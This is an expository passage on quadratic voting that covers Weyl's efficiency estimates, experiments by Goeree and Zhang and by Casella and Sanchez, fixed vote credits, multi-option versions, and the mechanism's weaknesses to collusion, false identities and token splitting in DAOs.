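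Weyl calls this the Bayesian underdog effect, following David Myatt's work on ordinary elections. The damage is modest because the outcome is wrong only when support lies between 67% and 80%, where the two sides' total values are fairly close. By Weyl's formulas, expected inefficiency in this example is 2.6%. It is 13.2% under majority rule, which passes the project whenever support exceeds 50%. The effect is also self-limiting, because if overbuying made the underdog the likely winner, its supporters would no longer think a close contest more likely than their opponents do.

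Weyl has no general theorem here, and even the claim that a single threshold separates the outcomes is a conjecture. He relies on examples, including more than 100 variations on the one above. In these, the welfare loss is never more than 5% under QV, while it is usually more than 10% under majority rule.

Majority rule performs better than QV in some cases. If values are spread symmetrically around an uncertain average, the majority in a large electorate is always on the side with the greater total value, so majority rule makes no mistakes, while QV makes some. When both the average and the individual values follow normal distributions, Weyl gives 2.2% as QV's worst-case welfare loss. But his formula for this example divides the loss by twice the attainable welfare, so the figure is 4.4% on the scale where 1 means that every decision is wrong.

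His California example, the referendum on Proposition 8 that banned same-sex marriage, is closer to a real decision. Weyl supposes that 4% of voters would pay an average of $34,000 each to defeat the ban, and that the other 96% would pay an average of $5,000 each, either to pass or to defeat it. He sets expected support at 52% of all voters, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On these assumptions, the ban increases total welfare only if at least 64% of the larger group want it. Solving his equation gives the support within that group needed to pass the ban as about 59% under QV and about 52% under majority rule.

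Expected inefficiency is 4% under QV and 47% under majority rule. If the standard deviation is 20 points, so that lopsided results are common, the figures fall to 1.2% and 7%. The contrast depends heavily on the $34,000, a rough estimate, but it shows that QV improves most on majority rule when a small group with a great deal at stake faces a narrow majority with much less at stake.

### Misjudged odds and expressive voting

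Millions of people vote in elections that one vote has almost no chance of deciding. Some presumably overestimate that chance, and others like to express an opinion. Weyl models both by multiplying each voter's incentive to buy votes by a personal factor that is unrelated to her value and has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s.

With an average value of zero, he finds that expected inefficiency in a large electorate approaches

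1/2 − 1/(2√(1 + s²))

This is about 5% when s is 0.5 and about 15% when s is 1. Such quirks don't average out even over a million voters, because in an evenly matched contest the sum of the values comes only from chance imbalance. That sum and the noise both grow in proportion to √N, so their ratio stays the same.

The more intensities vary, the larger s must be before QV does worse than majority rule. For normally distributed values, majority rule's inefficiency is 10%, and QV does worse once s exceeds about 0.76. (Weyl gives the break-even level as 57%, which is the variance, s², not the standard deviation.) He considers values of s much above 1 implausible, but that still leaves a plausible range in which QV does worse. In an evenly matched version of the California example, majority rule's inefficiency is 24% and the break-even level of s is 1.6. If the distribution of values has a tail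 like that of incomes, the inefficiency is 43% and the break-even level is about 7.

Some expressive voters may care about their share of all the votes cast, for instance because newspapers report the totals. This motive weakens as the electorate grows, and the inefficiency it causes is at most about s²/(4√N). At s = 1, this bound is 0.25% with 10,000 voters.

When one side is the favourite, the same habits make QV more efficient. People who buy votes regardless of the odds keep the favourite's lead large, so an extremist would have to pay far more to overturn it. With an income-like tail, Weyl estimates that inefficiency then falls as 1/N² instead of 1/√N. He labels these results on voter behaviour "claims", not "conjectures".

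All of this holds only if the personal factor is unrelated to value. Weyl acknowledges that a correlation between the two would probably cause lasting inefficiency, perhaps more than the underdog effect does, because rational beliefs would not limit it. He doesn't consider that case very realistic.

### Small groups

For fewer than about 50 voters, the theoretical bounds on inefficiency are too loose to be useful. Chandar and Weyl instead computed equilibria for a variety of distributions. According to Lalley and Weyl, none of these examples had an expected inefficiency above 4%, and most were well below it. In groups of moderate size, the approximate formulas overstated the loss by a factor of two or three. The computed equilibria assume that voters correctly calculate their best purchases, which is a demanding assumption for a committee.

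### Experiments with paid votes

Goeree and Zhang had 250 people in Zürich use both QV and majority rule in a laboratory. In every round, each person was equally likely to prefer either of two alternatives. Her preference had a 75% chance of being weak, worth 10 points, and a 25% chance of being strong, worth 70 points. She gained those points if her side won and lost them otherwise. Under QV, she could buy up to ten votes, in whole numbers, with the usual refund.

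Each group played 20 rounds under both rules, then chose one by majority vote and played another 20 rounds under it. Groups had three or eleven members, and the groups of eleven faced either a low or a high price.

| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 11, low price | Groups of 11, high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of v votes | 2v²/3 | v²/3 | 2v²/3 |
| Equilibrium votes, weak and strong | 1 and 5 | 1 and 7 | 1 and 5 |
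| Groups that chose QV | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Expected inefficiency, QV | 3.5% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Expected inefficiency, majority rule | 10.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |

The inefficiency figures cover the groups that chose QV, in the second half of the experiment. The majority-rule figures are for the same groups, assuming everyone had voted for her own side. (Goeree and Zhang report the share of surplus lost, which is twice the expected inefficiency.) QV did better than majority rule in all three settings, although in equilibrium its loss would have been zero or close to it.

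The remaining loss came mostly from rounds in which a majority with weak preferences faced a minority with more at stake in total. Majority rule gets all of these decisions wrong. QV's expected inefficiency in these rounds was between 22% and 29%, depending on the price. When the majority also had more at stake, QV was very rarely wrong.

People with weak preferences bought too many votes. In groups of three, they averaged 1.61 votes, while people with strong preferences averaged 4.39, so a sevenfold difference in value produced less than a threefold difference in votes. The ratio of votes was close to the square root of seven, which is what perfectly calculating voters would have produced if v votes had cost v³.

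Buyers also paid more attention to the price than to their influence. In groups of eleven, people with weak preferences would buy one vote at either price in equilibrium, but they bought significantly more at the low price. Goeree and Zhang can account for much of the behaviour with a model in which people make random errors and overestimate their chance of being decisive.

This misjudgement is correlated with value, the case Weyl set aside as unrealistic, but it did limited harm. If a very large, evenly matched electorate bought votes at the averages from the groups of three, the expected inefficiency would be about 2.6%, compared with 15.3% for majority rule. Random differences between voters would add to the 2.6%.

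People with weak preferences earned more under QV in all three settings, helped by the refunds, but people with strong preferences earned more only in the groups of three. In groups of eleven, those with strong preferences did about as well as under majority rule at the low price and worse at the high price, even though the theory predicts that both kinds of voter gain.

The experiment couldn't test the theory of extremists because neither side was ever the favourite and nobody could buy more than ten votes. Participants also knew how likely each value was, which left little scope for the underdog effect.

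Cárdenas, Mantilla and Zárate tested QV outside the laboratory in a 2014 field experiment, *Purchasing Votes without Cash*. Lalley and Weyl summarise its results together with those of the Zürich experiment, reporting that people on average bought more votes than the equilibrium predicts, but roughly in proportion to value. On that reading, QV performed well because people followed a simple habit, not because they calculated their chance of being pivotal. The Zürich averages fit this description only loosely.

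### Costly information and organised interests

Lalley and Weyl claim that QV is efficient. Critics object that this claim depends on voters having similar information, and that organised interest groups will make sure they don't.

Suppose the supporters of a spending project think one more vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, while the taxpayers who would pay for it think the chance is two in a million. Neither side can easily check its estimate. The taxpayers buy twice as many votes for each dollar they have at stake, so they can defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost. An interest group can create such a gap by giving its members good information about the race or by exaggerating how close it is.

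This kind of error is worse than the random misjudgements in Weyl's model because it pushes everyone on one side in the same direction, so it doesn't average out in a larger electorate. If one side's total value is less than twice the other's, a consistent twofold gap in beliefs can produce the wrong decision almost every time.

Weyl's analysis of the underdog effect offers a partial answer. Rational voters with different private evidence disagree about the odds, but in his examples the disagreement reduces welfare by at most about 5%. The analysis doesn't cover voters who believe what their own side's campaign tells them. How far those voters' beliefs diverge is an empirical question, which the Zürich experiment didn't test because it had no campaigns.

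The effort of voting creates another bias. Suppose a motion would cost 200 people $1.01 each and gain one person $100, and everyone's pivotality is 1 in 25. The 200 opponents buy 0.0202 votes each, or 4.04 in total, and the supporter buys 2. The motion fails, as it should. But a voter who buys her optimal number of votes, v, is only v² dollars better off on average, or 0.04 cents for each opponent. If voting takes even a minute, the opponents will stay at home. The supporter is $4 better off on average, so she will vote and the motion will pass.

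The benefit of turning out rises in proportion to a voter's value under majority rule, but with the square of her value under QV, so the same small inconvenience discourages people with weak preferences more sharply under QV. Weyl responds to the general problem of turnout that people evidently vote in large numbers, for reasons that simple self-interest doesn't capture. If they also did so under QV, the 200 opponents would still win.

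Money can also buy influence in ways that avoid the quadratic price. Suppose a campaign can win extra votes through advertising at $10 each. A wealthy supporter buys votes in her own name until the marginal price reaches $10, at five votes and a total of $25. After that, she does better to give her money to the campaign. Additional influence now has a flat price of $10, which lets the people with the strongest preferences dominate. Advertising presumably becomes less effective as the campaign spends more, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

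Campaign spending also distorts majority rule. Goeree and Zhang point out that people with strong preferences already use it to try to buy elections, and that the money often achieves nothing of social value, whereas payments under QV go back to the voters. But people could still advertise under QV, and an industry that already lobbies effectively would have another way to turn money into votes. A minority with a lot at stake but no lobby, like the opponents of Proposition 8 in Weyl's example, would gain a means of influence that majority rule doesn't offer.

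## Fixed vote credits and shifting votes between issues

Most organisations that use quadratic voting (QV) give everyone equal vote credits to divide among several issues, rather than charging money for votes. Casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. Unused credits are worthless and used credits aren't refunded, so the only drawback of voting on one issue is having fewer votes for the others.

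Fixed credits avoid two problems with votes bought with money. A voter with 100 credits can cast at most 10 votes on any issue, so one person with extreme views can't outvote a whole city. And since credits have no other use, voters spend them all, even when their votes are unlikely to be decisive. But a voter can now gain by moving votes from an issue where they would make no difference to one where they might.

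### Dividing a budget

Nina has 100 credits to spend on two yes-or-no issues, a library and a road. Getting her way is worth $3 to her on the library and $4 on the road. As before, write w for her value on an issue and q for her pivotality there. If q doesn't depend on how many votes she casts, her votes gain her

q₁w₁v₁ + q₂w₂v₂

on average. She wants to make this as large as possible while keeping v₁² + v₂² within 100.

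When she already has v votes on an issue, one more credit buys about 1/(2v) of a vote, which is worth qw/(2v) to her. If that amount were larger for the library than for the road, she would gain by moving credits to the library. At the best ballot it is the same for both, so her votes are proportional to qw. With a budget of B credits, her votes on issue k are

v_k = √B × q_k w_k / √((q₁w₁)² + (q₂w₂)² + …)

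*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) derives this formula for the case where an extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome on each issue, using a model suggested by Glen Weyl. In that case, Nina casts 6 votes on the library and 8 on the road, using 36 and 64 credits. This is her honest ballot, because her votes are in the same ratio as her values. If the road is already decided, her best ballot is 10 votes on the library and none on the road.

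| Pivotality on the road | Best votes, library and road | Share of the best ballot's benefit that 6 and 8 would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the library | 6 and 8 | 100% |
| Half as high | 8.3 and 5.5 | 94% |
| Zero | 10 and 0 | 60% |

Nina therefore has little to gain from misreporting unless one contest is much closer than the other. Only the ratio between her chances of casting the decisive vote in each contest matters, so she doesn't have to estimate the tiny chances themselves. She only has to guess which contest is closer, which is much easier and makes this kind of manipulation practical for ordinary voters.

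The quadratic price keeps her from spending all her credits on one issue. If each vote cost one credit, she would spend them all on the issue with the higher qw, and a small change in her beliefs could move her whole budget to the other.

She can do even better if she knows exactly how the others have voted. Suppose she is behind by 6.5 votes on each issue. Her honest ballot wins the road but loses the library, whereas casting seven votes on each would use 98 credits and win both.

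### When everybody moves their votes

Suppose nine people have 100 credits each. Five support the library and each have $3 at stake on it and $4 on the road. Four oppose the library and each have $4 at stake on it and $3 on the road. The library should fail, because its opponents have $16 at stake and its supporters have $15. If everyone votes honestly, it fails by 32 votes to 30.

But if everyone thinks the road is already decided, they all put their 10 votes on the library, and it passes by 50 to 40. The credits no longer show how strongly voters feel, and the result is the same as under majority rule. This also happens if the ballot has only one yes-or-no question, since voters have nothing else to spend their credits on.

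If only the supporters realise that the road is settled, they win by 50 to 32. An organised group that knows which contests are close can therefore gain an advantage over voters who spread their credits honestly.

An issue can also become close because everyone believes it is settled. Once all nine people have moved their credits off the road, a single vote would decide it, so somebody would gain by moving credits back. In equilibrium, the issues that voters believe are close must actually be close when they vote on those beliefs. Casella and Sanchez noted that nobody had worked out the equilibrium theory for QV with credits across several elections. Their formula assumes that the chance that a vote is pivotal doesn't change with the number of votes a person casts, which they acknowledge is generally false in equilibrium. They suggest that the deviations may be too subtle for voters to notice.

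### Equal budgets and unequal stakes

Even if everyone votes honestly, votes cast from equal budgets don't show how much each person cares overall. Suppose Omar has $300 at stake on the library and $400 on the road, a hundred times as much as Nina. His best ballot is the same as hers, with 6 votes on the library and 8 on the road. If he opposes the library, two supporters with Nina's stakes would outvote him by 12 to 6, although they have $6 at stake between them and he has $300. If people paid for votes with money and each vote were equally likely to change the outcome, he would buy a hundred times as many votes as each of them.

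Omar hasn't understated anything, and no other ballot would let him express the difference. The formula divides each person's values by the square root of the sum of the squared values, so multiplying all of them by a hundred doesn't change the result.

Fixed vote credits also favour people who care about only one issue. Someone with $5 at stake on the library and nothing on the road casts 10 votes on the library. Someone with $6 at stake on each issue casts about 7 votes on each, and so has less influence on the library decision despite having more at stake in it.

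Casella and Sanchez point out that the problem disappears if the divisor is similar for all voters, for example because the ballot contains very many issues. Adding issues works if each person feels strongly about some and weakly about others, but it doesn't help with a person who has more at stake on nearly all of them.

One can also defend the loss of overall intensity. Omar might have $300 at stake because the library matters greatly to him, or because he is rich and $300 means little to him. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed equal credits for public elections to stop wealthy people from buying influence. Equal credits remove the effect of wealth, but they also remove differences in how much people care overall. This is no loss under a standard of welfare that gives every person's preferences the same total weight, but under the utilitarian standard it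 can lead to the wrong decision even without manipulation.

### Several options in one election

Voters can also use credits to choose one winner from several options, a version that Georgescu and colleagues define formally. Each voter has a budget of B credits and can cast a whole number of votes for or against each option, as long as the squares of those numbers add up to no more than B. The option with the highest net total wins, with ties broken at random. Voters care only about which option wins, because unspent credits have no value.

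Favourite betrayal already arises with paid votes, but it is harder to avoid with a fixed budget, because even a voter who feels very strongly can't cast more votes than her credits allow.

Suppose Nina values option X at 910, Y at 900 and Z at 0. The other voters' net vote totals are −100 for X, 7 for Y and 10 for Z. With 8 credits, Nina can't make X win, but she can make Y beat Z 9 to 8 by casting two votes for Y and two against Z. That leaves no credits for X, her favourite.

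A more honest ballot would be one vote each for X and Y and two against Z. Y and Z would then tie at 8 votes each, which is worth 450 to her on average instead of 900. No ballot that rates X at least as high as Y does better, so she has to rate Y above X, her favourite, to make sure that Y wins.

(Georgescu and colleagues use the same totals with a budget of 16 credits and have the voter cast four votes for Y. With that budget she doesn't need to betray X, because four votes against Z would also elect Y, by 7 to 6. The smaller budget closes that loophole.)

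They also compare QV with other voting systems. In approval voting, voters mark every option they find acceptable, and in score voting, they rate each option on a fixed scale. Neither system ever gives a voter a reason to rate another option above her favourite. Plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points according to each voter's ranking, sometimes do.

QV does better on some other tests. For example, adding a losing near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner. But the proof assumes that voters leave their other votes unchanged when the new option appears, so it doesn't show that QV resists strategic voting.

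### Finding a profitable ballot

Georgescu and colleagues prove that their check for profitable ballot changes runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

To check whether a set of ballots is a Nash equilibrium, the computer tests, for each voter, whether a different ballot would give her a better result, given everyone else's votes. Trying every possible ballot is infeasible, because with ten options and 100 credits there are roughly 25 billion.

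The algorithm tries each possible winning total. A voter with B credits can't move any option by more than √B votes, so there are only about 2√B totals to try. For each total, the algorithm calculates how many credits the voter needs to bring each option exactly to that total, and how many to keep the option below it. Many options are already below the total and need no credits to stay there.

The computer then goes through the options one at a time, keeping a table of the best result for each number of joint winners and each amount spent. This resembles packing the most valuable items into a suitcase with a weight limit. The calculation for one voter takes on the order of m²B√B steps, where m is the number of options. With ten options and 100 credits, a computer can do the roughly 100,000 steps almost instantly.

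For paid votes, the algorithm is more complicated because the voter has no fixed budget, but it still takes polynomial time. In both versions, the voter needs to know only the other voters' total for each option, so published running totals would be enough.

The theorem concerns checking ballots that somebody has already proposed. It doesn't say how to find an equilibrium, or whether voters would reach one.

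### Paid votes over several options

There is a stronger result for large groups that pay for votes with money. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, study a version in which voters can support or oppose each option and the organiser returns every payment to the other voters. A lottery chooses the winner. If option k has a net total of A_k votes, its chance of winning is

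p_k = e^(A_k) / (e^(A₁) + e^(A₂) + …)

Each extra vote multiplies an option's odds against a rival by about 2.7, so a lead of ten votes makes victory nearly certain.

Voters still have reason to neglect their favourites. Let c be the price of the first vote, u_k a voter's value for option k, and ū her average value over the lottery. Increasing her votes for option k raises her expected value at a rate of p_k(u_k − ū), while the marginal cost is 2c times the number of votes. Her best purchase is therefore

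a_k = p_k(u_k − ū) / (2c)

Suppose Nina again values X, Y and Z at 910, 900 and 0, and their chances of winning are 1%, 49% and 50%. She buys 48 times as many votes for Y as for X, although she slightly prefers X.

Eguia and colleagues nevertheless prove that the probability of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches 1 as the group grows. This holds in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which all voters follow the same strategy. Each voter's payment approaches zero.

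The total number of votes grows without limit even as each person's purchase shrinks, so eventually nobody can buy enough votes to affect the result. This rules out the extremists who appear in Lalley and Weyl's model. Pivotality still differs between options, as it does for Nina, but the difference is the same for all voters. Voters must be able to vote against options, because otherwise equilibria that choose the wrong option can also exist.

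The theorem assumes that voters draw their values independently from the same distribution, and that the options have different average values. Eguia and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in small groups or when preferences are correlated, and that it doesn't protect against collusion. The theorem also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, so they don't recommend the mechanism as the main way for democracies to make ideological choices, and consider it more relevant to shareholders or associations of firms.

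Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, give guarantees for groups of any size, without assuming anything about how values are distributed. They assume that voters know one another's values and that no value is negative. With two options, the same mechanism secures at least

1 − (2/T)^(2/5)

of the best attainable total value, where T is the total value of the better option divided by the largest value any one person places on either option. When T is 100, the guarantee is 79%. It rises to 92% when T is 1,000 and 97% when T is 10,000. These are worst-case bounds, so actual results may be much better. To obtain them, the organiser has to set the price using the largest individual value, whereas the theorem of Eguia and colleagues holds at any price.

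With m options, Monroe and Waggoner's bound guarantees only 1/m of the best total. Picking the winner at random would achieve that too, so a small group choosing among many options can take no reassurance from the bound.

Georgescu and colleagues argue that the large-group result carries over to credits because payments shrink towards zero as the group grows, so any budget will eventually be large enough. But their argument requires voters to value leftover credits like leftover money. Their own definition makes leftover credits worthless, so voters have no reason to save any. If there are only two options, everyone casts as many votes as possible and the result is majority rule, which can choose the wrong side in a group of any size.

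### Four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test voting rules on four propositions being prepared for that year's state ballot. One would have restored bilingual education in public schools, and another would have required police to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. The other two concerned teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

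Participants first said how they would vote on each of the four propositions, then divided 100 points among them by importance. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure welfare. They then randomly assigned participants to QV or to *storable votes*, a related system developed by Casella. After they removed unusable responses, 313 people remained in the QV group and 306 in the storable votes group.

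In the storable-votes group, everyone had one regular vote per proposition and one bonus vote to add to any of them. The QV group chose from a simplified menu that approximated a budget of four credits. A person who picked two yellow votes, for example, had to cast them on two different propositions and abstain on the rest. Casella and Sanchez (2018) report in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* how many people chose each kind of vote, and how many would have done so if they had followed their own points and considered all votes equally likely to matter.

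| Choice | Votes and weight of each | Cost in credits at quadratic prices | Chose it | Should have chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 votes, weight 1 | 4.0 | 9% | 13% |
| Green | 3 votes, weight 1.2 | 4.3 | 16% | 28% |
| Yellow | 2 votes, weight 1.5 | 4.5 | 35% | 35% |
| Red | 1 vote, weight 2 | 4.0 | 40% | 24% |

People concentrated their votes too much, even though the menu gave slightly more voting power to those who spread them over two or three propositions.

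Majority rule, QV and storable votes all produced the same four outcomes. The immigration measure came closest to a different outcome, losing 136 to 130 under majority rule and 124.6 to 124.4 under QV. Four outcomes from one group of people are weak evidence about a voting rule, so Casella and Sanchez simulated more elections by *bootstrapping*. They drew 313 people at random from the QV group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and counted the votes on all four propositions. They did this 10,000 times, then did the same with the storable-votes group.

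In simulated QV elections based on people's actual choices, the side with fewer supporters won at least one proposition 35% of the time. QV captured 98% of the available improvement in welfare over deciding at random, while majority rule captured about 95%. But 36% of the elections with a minority victory had lower welfare than majority rule would have produced.

The two groups happened to differ in their views on immigration, which makes a direct comparison of the systems misleading. Casella and Sanchez therefore also combined the groups and simulated how people would vote under three assumptions. In one, voters followed a statistical model of the observed choices. In another, they voted optimally given equal pivotality, and in the third they mixed optimal and random choices. These are the averages:

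| | Majority rule | Storable votes | QV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with a minority victory | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of surplus captured | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Minority-victory elections with lower welfare than majority rule | None | 14% | 13% |

Expected inefficiency is half the missing surplus, or roughly 5% for majority rule, 3% for storable votes and 1.5% for QV. The differences in average surplus were not statistically significant. QV's additional minority victories mostly brought small gains.

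In simulations based on the original QV group, adding one regular vote per proposition to QV reduced minority victories from 30% of elections to 19%. The share of those victories with lower welfare fell from 31% to 18%, and the surplus barely changed. The regular votes partly offset people's habit of concentrating their votes.

Participants showed little sign of looking for close contests. Immigration received the most red votes, but it was both the closest contest and the issue to which people gave the most points, so either could explain the votes. The storable-votes group offers a better test. Casella and Sanchez estimate that voters in this group cast 63% of bonus votes on an issue because it was their highest priority and only 4% (with a range of zero to 14%) on immigration because it was close. Most of the remaining choices looked random.

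At the end of the survey, participants saw the results of an earlier poll and could revise their ballots. About 10% did, which barely changed the totals. This was a weak test of strategy, because the poll had fewer than 100 respondents and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, too wide to rule out any outcome. Voters might behave differently if they had reliable polls or if a campaign told them where to put their credits. None of the QV simulations included voters who shifted credits towards close contests.

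A laboratory study also suggests that people can do well without calculating the best strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that participants cast more votes on decisions they cared about more, but not in the numbers that equilibrium theory predicts. Welfare was still very close to what the theory predicted.

Random mistakes seem fairly harmless. When Casella and Sanchez simulated people choosing at random where to concentrate their votes, both systems performed about as well as majority rule on average. Mistakes that favour one side can do more damage. In the storable-votes group, supporters of the immigration measure gave it more points in total than its opponents did, yet the bonus votes increased the opponents' lead. Storable votes captured 80% of the surplus with these actual choices, compared with 92% when everyone put the bonus vote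 on their highest priority. Only a few dozen people caused the imbalance, which may have been chance, but a campaign could create a similar one deliberately.

The experiment couldn't measure the loss of overall intensity because everyone had the same 100 points for stating importance. The welfare measure therefore treated people like Nina and Omar as equals, just as the ballots did. Participants also had no financial reason to report their points truthfully. Because the menu gave equal weight to every vote a person cast, someone with values of 3 and 4 on two propositions couldn't express the difference, even if she wanted to be honest.

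## Collusion and false identities in quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting (QV), V votes cost V² when bought through one account but only V²/M when split evenly among M people or accounts.

If each recruit wants a bribe of b dollars on top of the price of the votes, spreading V votes evenly over M recruits costs V²/M + bM. The total is lowest with V/√b recruits, when it equals 2V√b. With bribes of $1, a buyer pays $32 for 16 votes and $320 for 160 votes, while an honest buyer would pay $256 and $25,600. The briber therefore pays a flat $2 per vote, which favours the people with the strongest preferences.

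Splitting votes among several people lowers their total cost because the price rises faster than the number of votes. If v votes cost v to the power p, spreading them evenly over M people divides the cost by M^(p−1), so collusion saves more when p is higher. A reader commenting on the Overcoming Bias post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* treats ordinary voting as the case where p is infinite. In that case nobody can buy a second vote at any price, so people can gain votes only by winning over others, and the reader describes political parties as an organised way of doing that.

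### Cheaper votes and bigger purchases

Weyl separates two effects of collusion, only one of which changes decisions. In the earlier example of a group of thirty, a project passes by 80 votes to 60, and each vote changes its chance of passing by one percentage point. Each Bruce buys four votes against the project and each Carla buys two.

Suppose one Bruce and one Carla agree to split their six votes evenly, buying three each. They pay $18 instead of $20, and the project still passes. Most of the $2 they save comes out of other voters' refunds.

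Suppose three Bruces agree to treat one another's gains as their own. Alone, each stops at four votes, because a fifth would cost more than it is worth to him. But every vote he buys is worth just as much to each of his two friends, so together they do best by buying 12 each. The opposition rises from 60 votes to 84 and blocks the project, at a net loss of $4,000 to the thirty. Each colluder pays an extra $128, but he expects the group's 24 extra votes to raise his chance of winning by 24 percentage points, which is worth $192 to him.

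In general, a coalition of M people buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately. If each side in this example formed a single coalition, the ten supporters would buy 800 votes and the twenty opponents 1,200. The project would fail, as it would under majority rule, because the larger coalition multiplies its votes by more.

The refund makes collusion even cheaper in small groups. When M of N voters collude, a fraction (M−1)/(N−1) of each colluder's payment goes back to the other colluders. This fraction is about 7% when three of thirty voters collude and 50% when two members of a three-person committee do.

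But the agreement is fragile. If a Bruce secretly buys four votes instead of 12, he saves $128 and loses eight percentage points, worth $64 to him. His net gain from cheating grows with the square of the number of extra votes the coalition asks him to buy.

### How many colluders it takes

Weyl asks how large a coalition would have to be to spoil a large election. He gives the colluders every advantage by assuming that they know one another's values, act as one, and are the M people on their side with the most at stake. He labels his answers "claims", which rest on approximations instead of full proofs.

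In the earlier example of a city of a million, a project leads by about 20 votes because no single opponent would pay more than $400 to overturn it. Two opponents can overturn it if each buys just over ten votes for about $100. More than a third of the city would lose over $100 from the project, so willing pairs are easy to find. Ten colluders would need to spend only about $4 each.

Neither member of the pair has a reason to break their agreement. Once one has bought her ten votes, the other's ten decide the result and cost him less than that result is worth to him. So if nobody else expects collusion, two people can defeat a project worth $20 million to the city.

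Weyl's calculations for the California referendum assume that a few people have enormous stakes. Each time the stake doubles, the number of people with at least that much to lose falls to about an eighth. The most extreme person therefore accounts for much of a small coalition's total stake, so recruiting a second person helps less than it does in the city. Even so, Weyl estimates that three to seven unexpected colluders would suffice in the whole state, which he concedes is hardly better than the two needed to defeat the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

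A larger electorate gives little extra protection. The required coalition grows roughly as the tenth root of the number of voters, so a thousand times as many voters only doubles it. (For contests with a clear favourite, Weyl states the rate as the fourteenth root, but his derivation gives the tenth.)

The temptation to cheat on fellow colluders protects against collusion better in some elections than in others. When the sides are evenly matched, every colluder, like Bruce, does better by buying fewer votes than promised. When one side is the favourite, a colluder's votes may be needed to win, but she still won't spend more than the result is worth to her. In the California example, this limit raises the required coalition to nearly 100 people. Weyl thinks a group that large would struggle to stay hidden, since its most likely members would be wealthy and opinionated. In the city, where nobody's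 stake is enormous, the two colluders keep their agreement, so the temptation to cheat offers no protection.

### When other voters expect collusion

Weyl considers the reaction of other voters the strongest check on collusion. If people suspect a secret coalition, they think a close result is more likely and buy more votes, which increases the lead the coalition has to overturn.

His approximation gives a limit on how often a coalition can succeed when everyone knows the odds. For a coalition of M people in the city, the limit is M²/50,000. M is squared because each of the M colluders buys M times as many votes as she would alone.

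| Colluders in the city | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 5 |

The figure for one colluder is the chance that a lone extremist appears. If coalitions of ten succeeded more often than one time in 500, the other voters would buy enough votes to stop them. But this protection depends on voters knowing roughly how common secret coalitions are. If they underestimate that frequency by a factor of ten, a coalition of ten can succeed one time in 50.

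For California, Weyl estimates that a coalition of the 100 strongest opponents would raise expected inefficiency from 0.058% to about 0.5% if voters expected the coalition. He thinks serious damage would require roughly a thousand colluders.

He doesn't show how he calculated the 0.5%, which looks too low. He gives one approximation for how likely a coalition is to have enough at stake, and another for how many votes the public buys in response. Together they imply that inefficiency grows roughly as M^(5/4) in this example, so a hundred colluders would raise it about 300-fold, to nearly 20%.

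Weyl has since restated his results on collusion more formally, but they still depend on unproved conjectures about how voters behave in equilibrium. Georgescu and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that he "proves" that a harmful coalition must be large, for example the square root of the number of voters. A bound of that size also holds only if the other voters expect the coalition.

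### One person with many accounts

A person with L accounts gets cheaper votes but has no partners' gains to add to her own, so she buys L times as many votes as she would with one account. Three colluding Bruces buy 36 votes, while one Bruce with three accounts buys 12, four in each name. Each account looks like an honest Bruce's. With seven accounts he would buy 28 votes for $112, enough to block the project by himself.

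A voter who uses false identities has no partner who might cheat or inform on them, so the reaction of other voters matters even more than it does with collusion. Weyl estimates that in California, one person posing as one to two dozen voters could do significant damage if nobody expected it. If voters did expect it, that person would need hundreds of thousands of identities, which the authorities would be unlikely to miss. In the city example, someone with 20 accounts could overturn the lead for about $20 instead of $400. If voters knew the odds, this could happen at most about once in 2,500 votes.

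On a blockchain, anyone can create accounts, called wallets, without proving who they are. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that manage shared funds by voting, usually give members one vote per digital token. Some designers have proposed giving a wallet with w tokens √w votes instead, to limit the power of large holders. Unlike in paid QV, voters keep their tokens, but splitting works the same way. A holder who spreads tokens evenly over n wallets multiplies their votes by √n.

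Supporters of quadratic voting argued that fees would make it impractical to split tokens among many wallets, since each wallet costs something to fund and to vote with. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that fees don't solve the problem. Suppose the fees are one token per wallet. A voter with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes if she keeps them in one wallet. She does best by putting two tokens in each of 5,000 wallets, one for the fees and one to vote with, which gives her 5,000 votes. With 20,000 tokens, she could get 10,000 votes.

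With a fee of c tokens per wallet, a holder of a tokens can get about a/(2√c) votes by splitting her tokens across wallets. Each vote then costs about 2√c tokens, the same flat price that a buyer of bribed recruits faces, with the fee in place of the bribe. Raising the fee makes votes more expensive for everyone who splits, but somebody with twice the tokens still gets twice the votes. Bennett and colleagues show that, with constant fees per wallet, a splitter's votes grow at least in proportion to her tokens under any rule based only on wallet balances.

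They also recalculated the ten most recent completed votes at each of five large DAOs as if the square-root rule had applied. An attacker who split her tokens optimally across wallets would have had between 1,172 and 4,039 times as many votes as she would have had with the same tokens in one wallet. At Uniswap, a currency exchange run on a blockchain, she could have captured a vote worth $300 million for about $75,000. The same money spent through a single wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes she needed.

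These figures depend on the attacker splitting her tokens while other holders do not. If everybody split their tokens, voting power would again be roughly proportional to tokens, and the square-root rule would have little effect beyond adding fees.

### VCG and two colluders

VCG is strategyproof for individuals, but two people can defeat it without paying anything. For example, the motion worth $9 to Dora and $4 to Emil should fail because it would cost Frank $16. But if Dora and Emil each state a value of $17, the stated total is $18 in favour and the motion passes.

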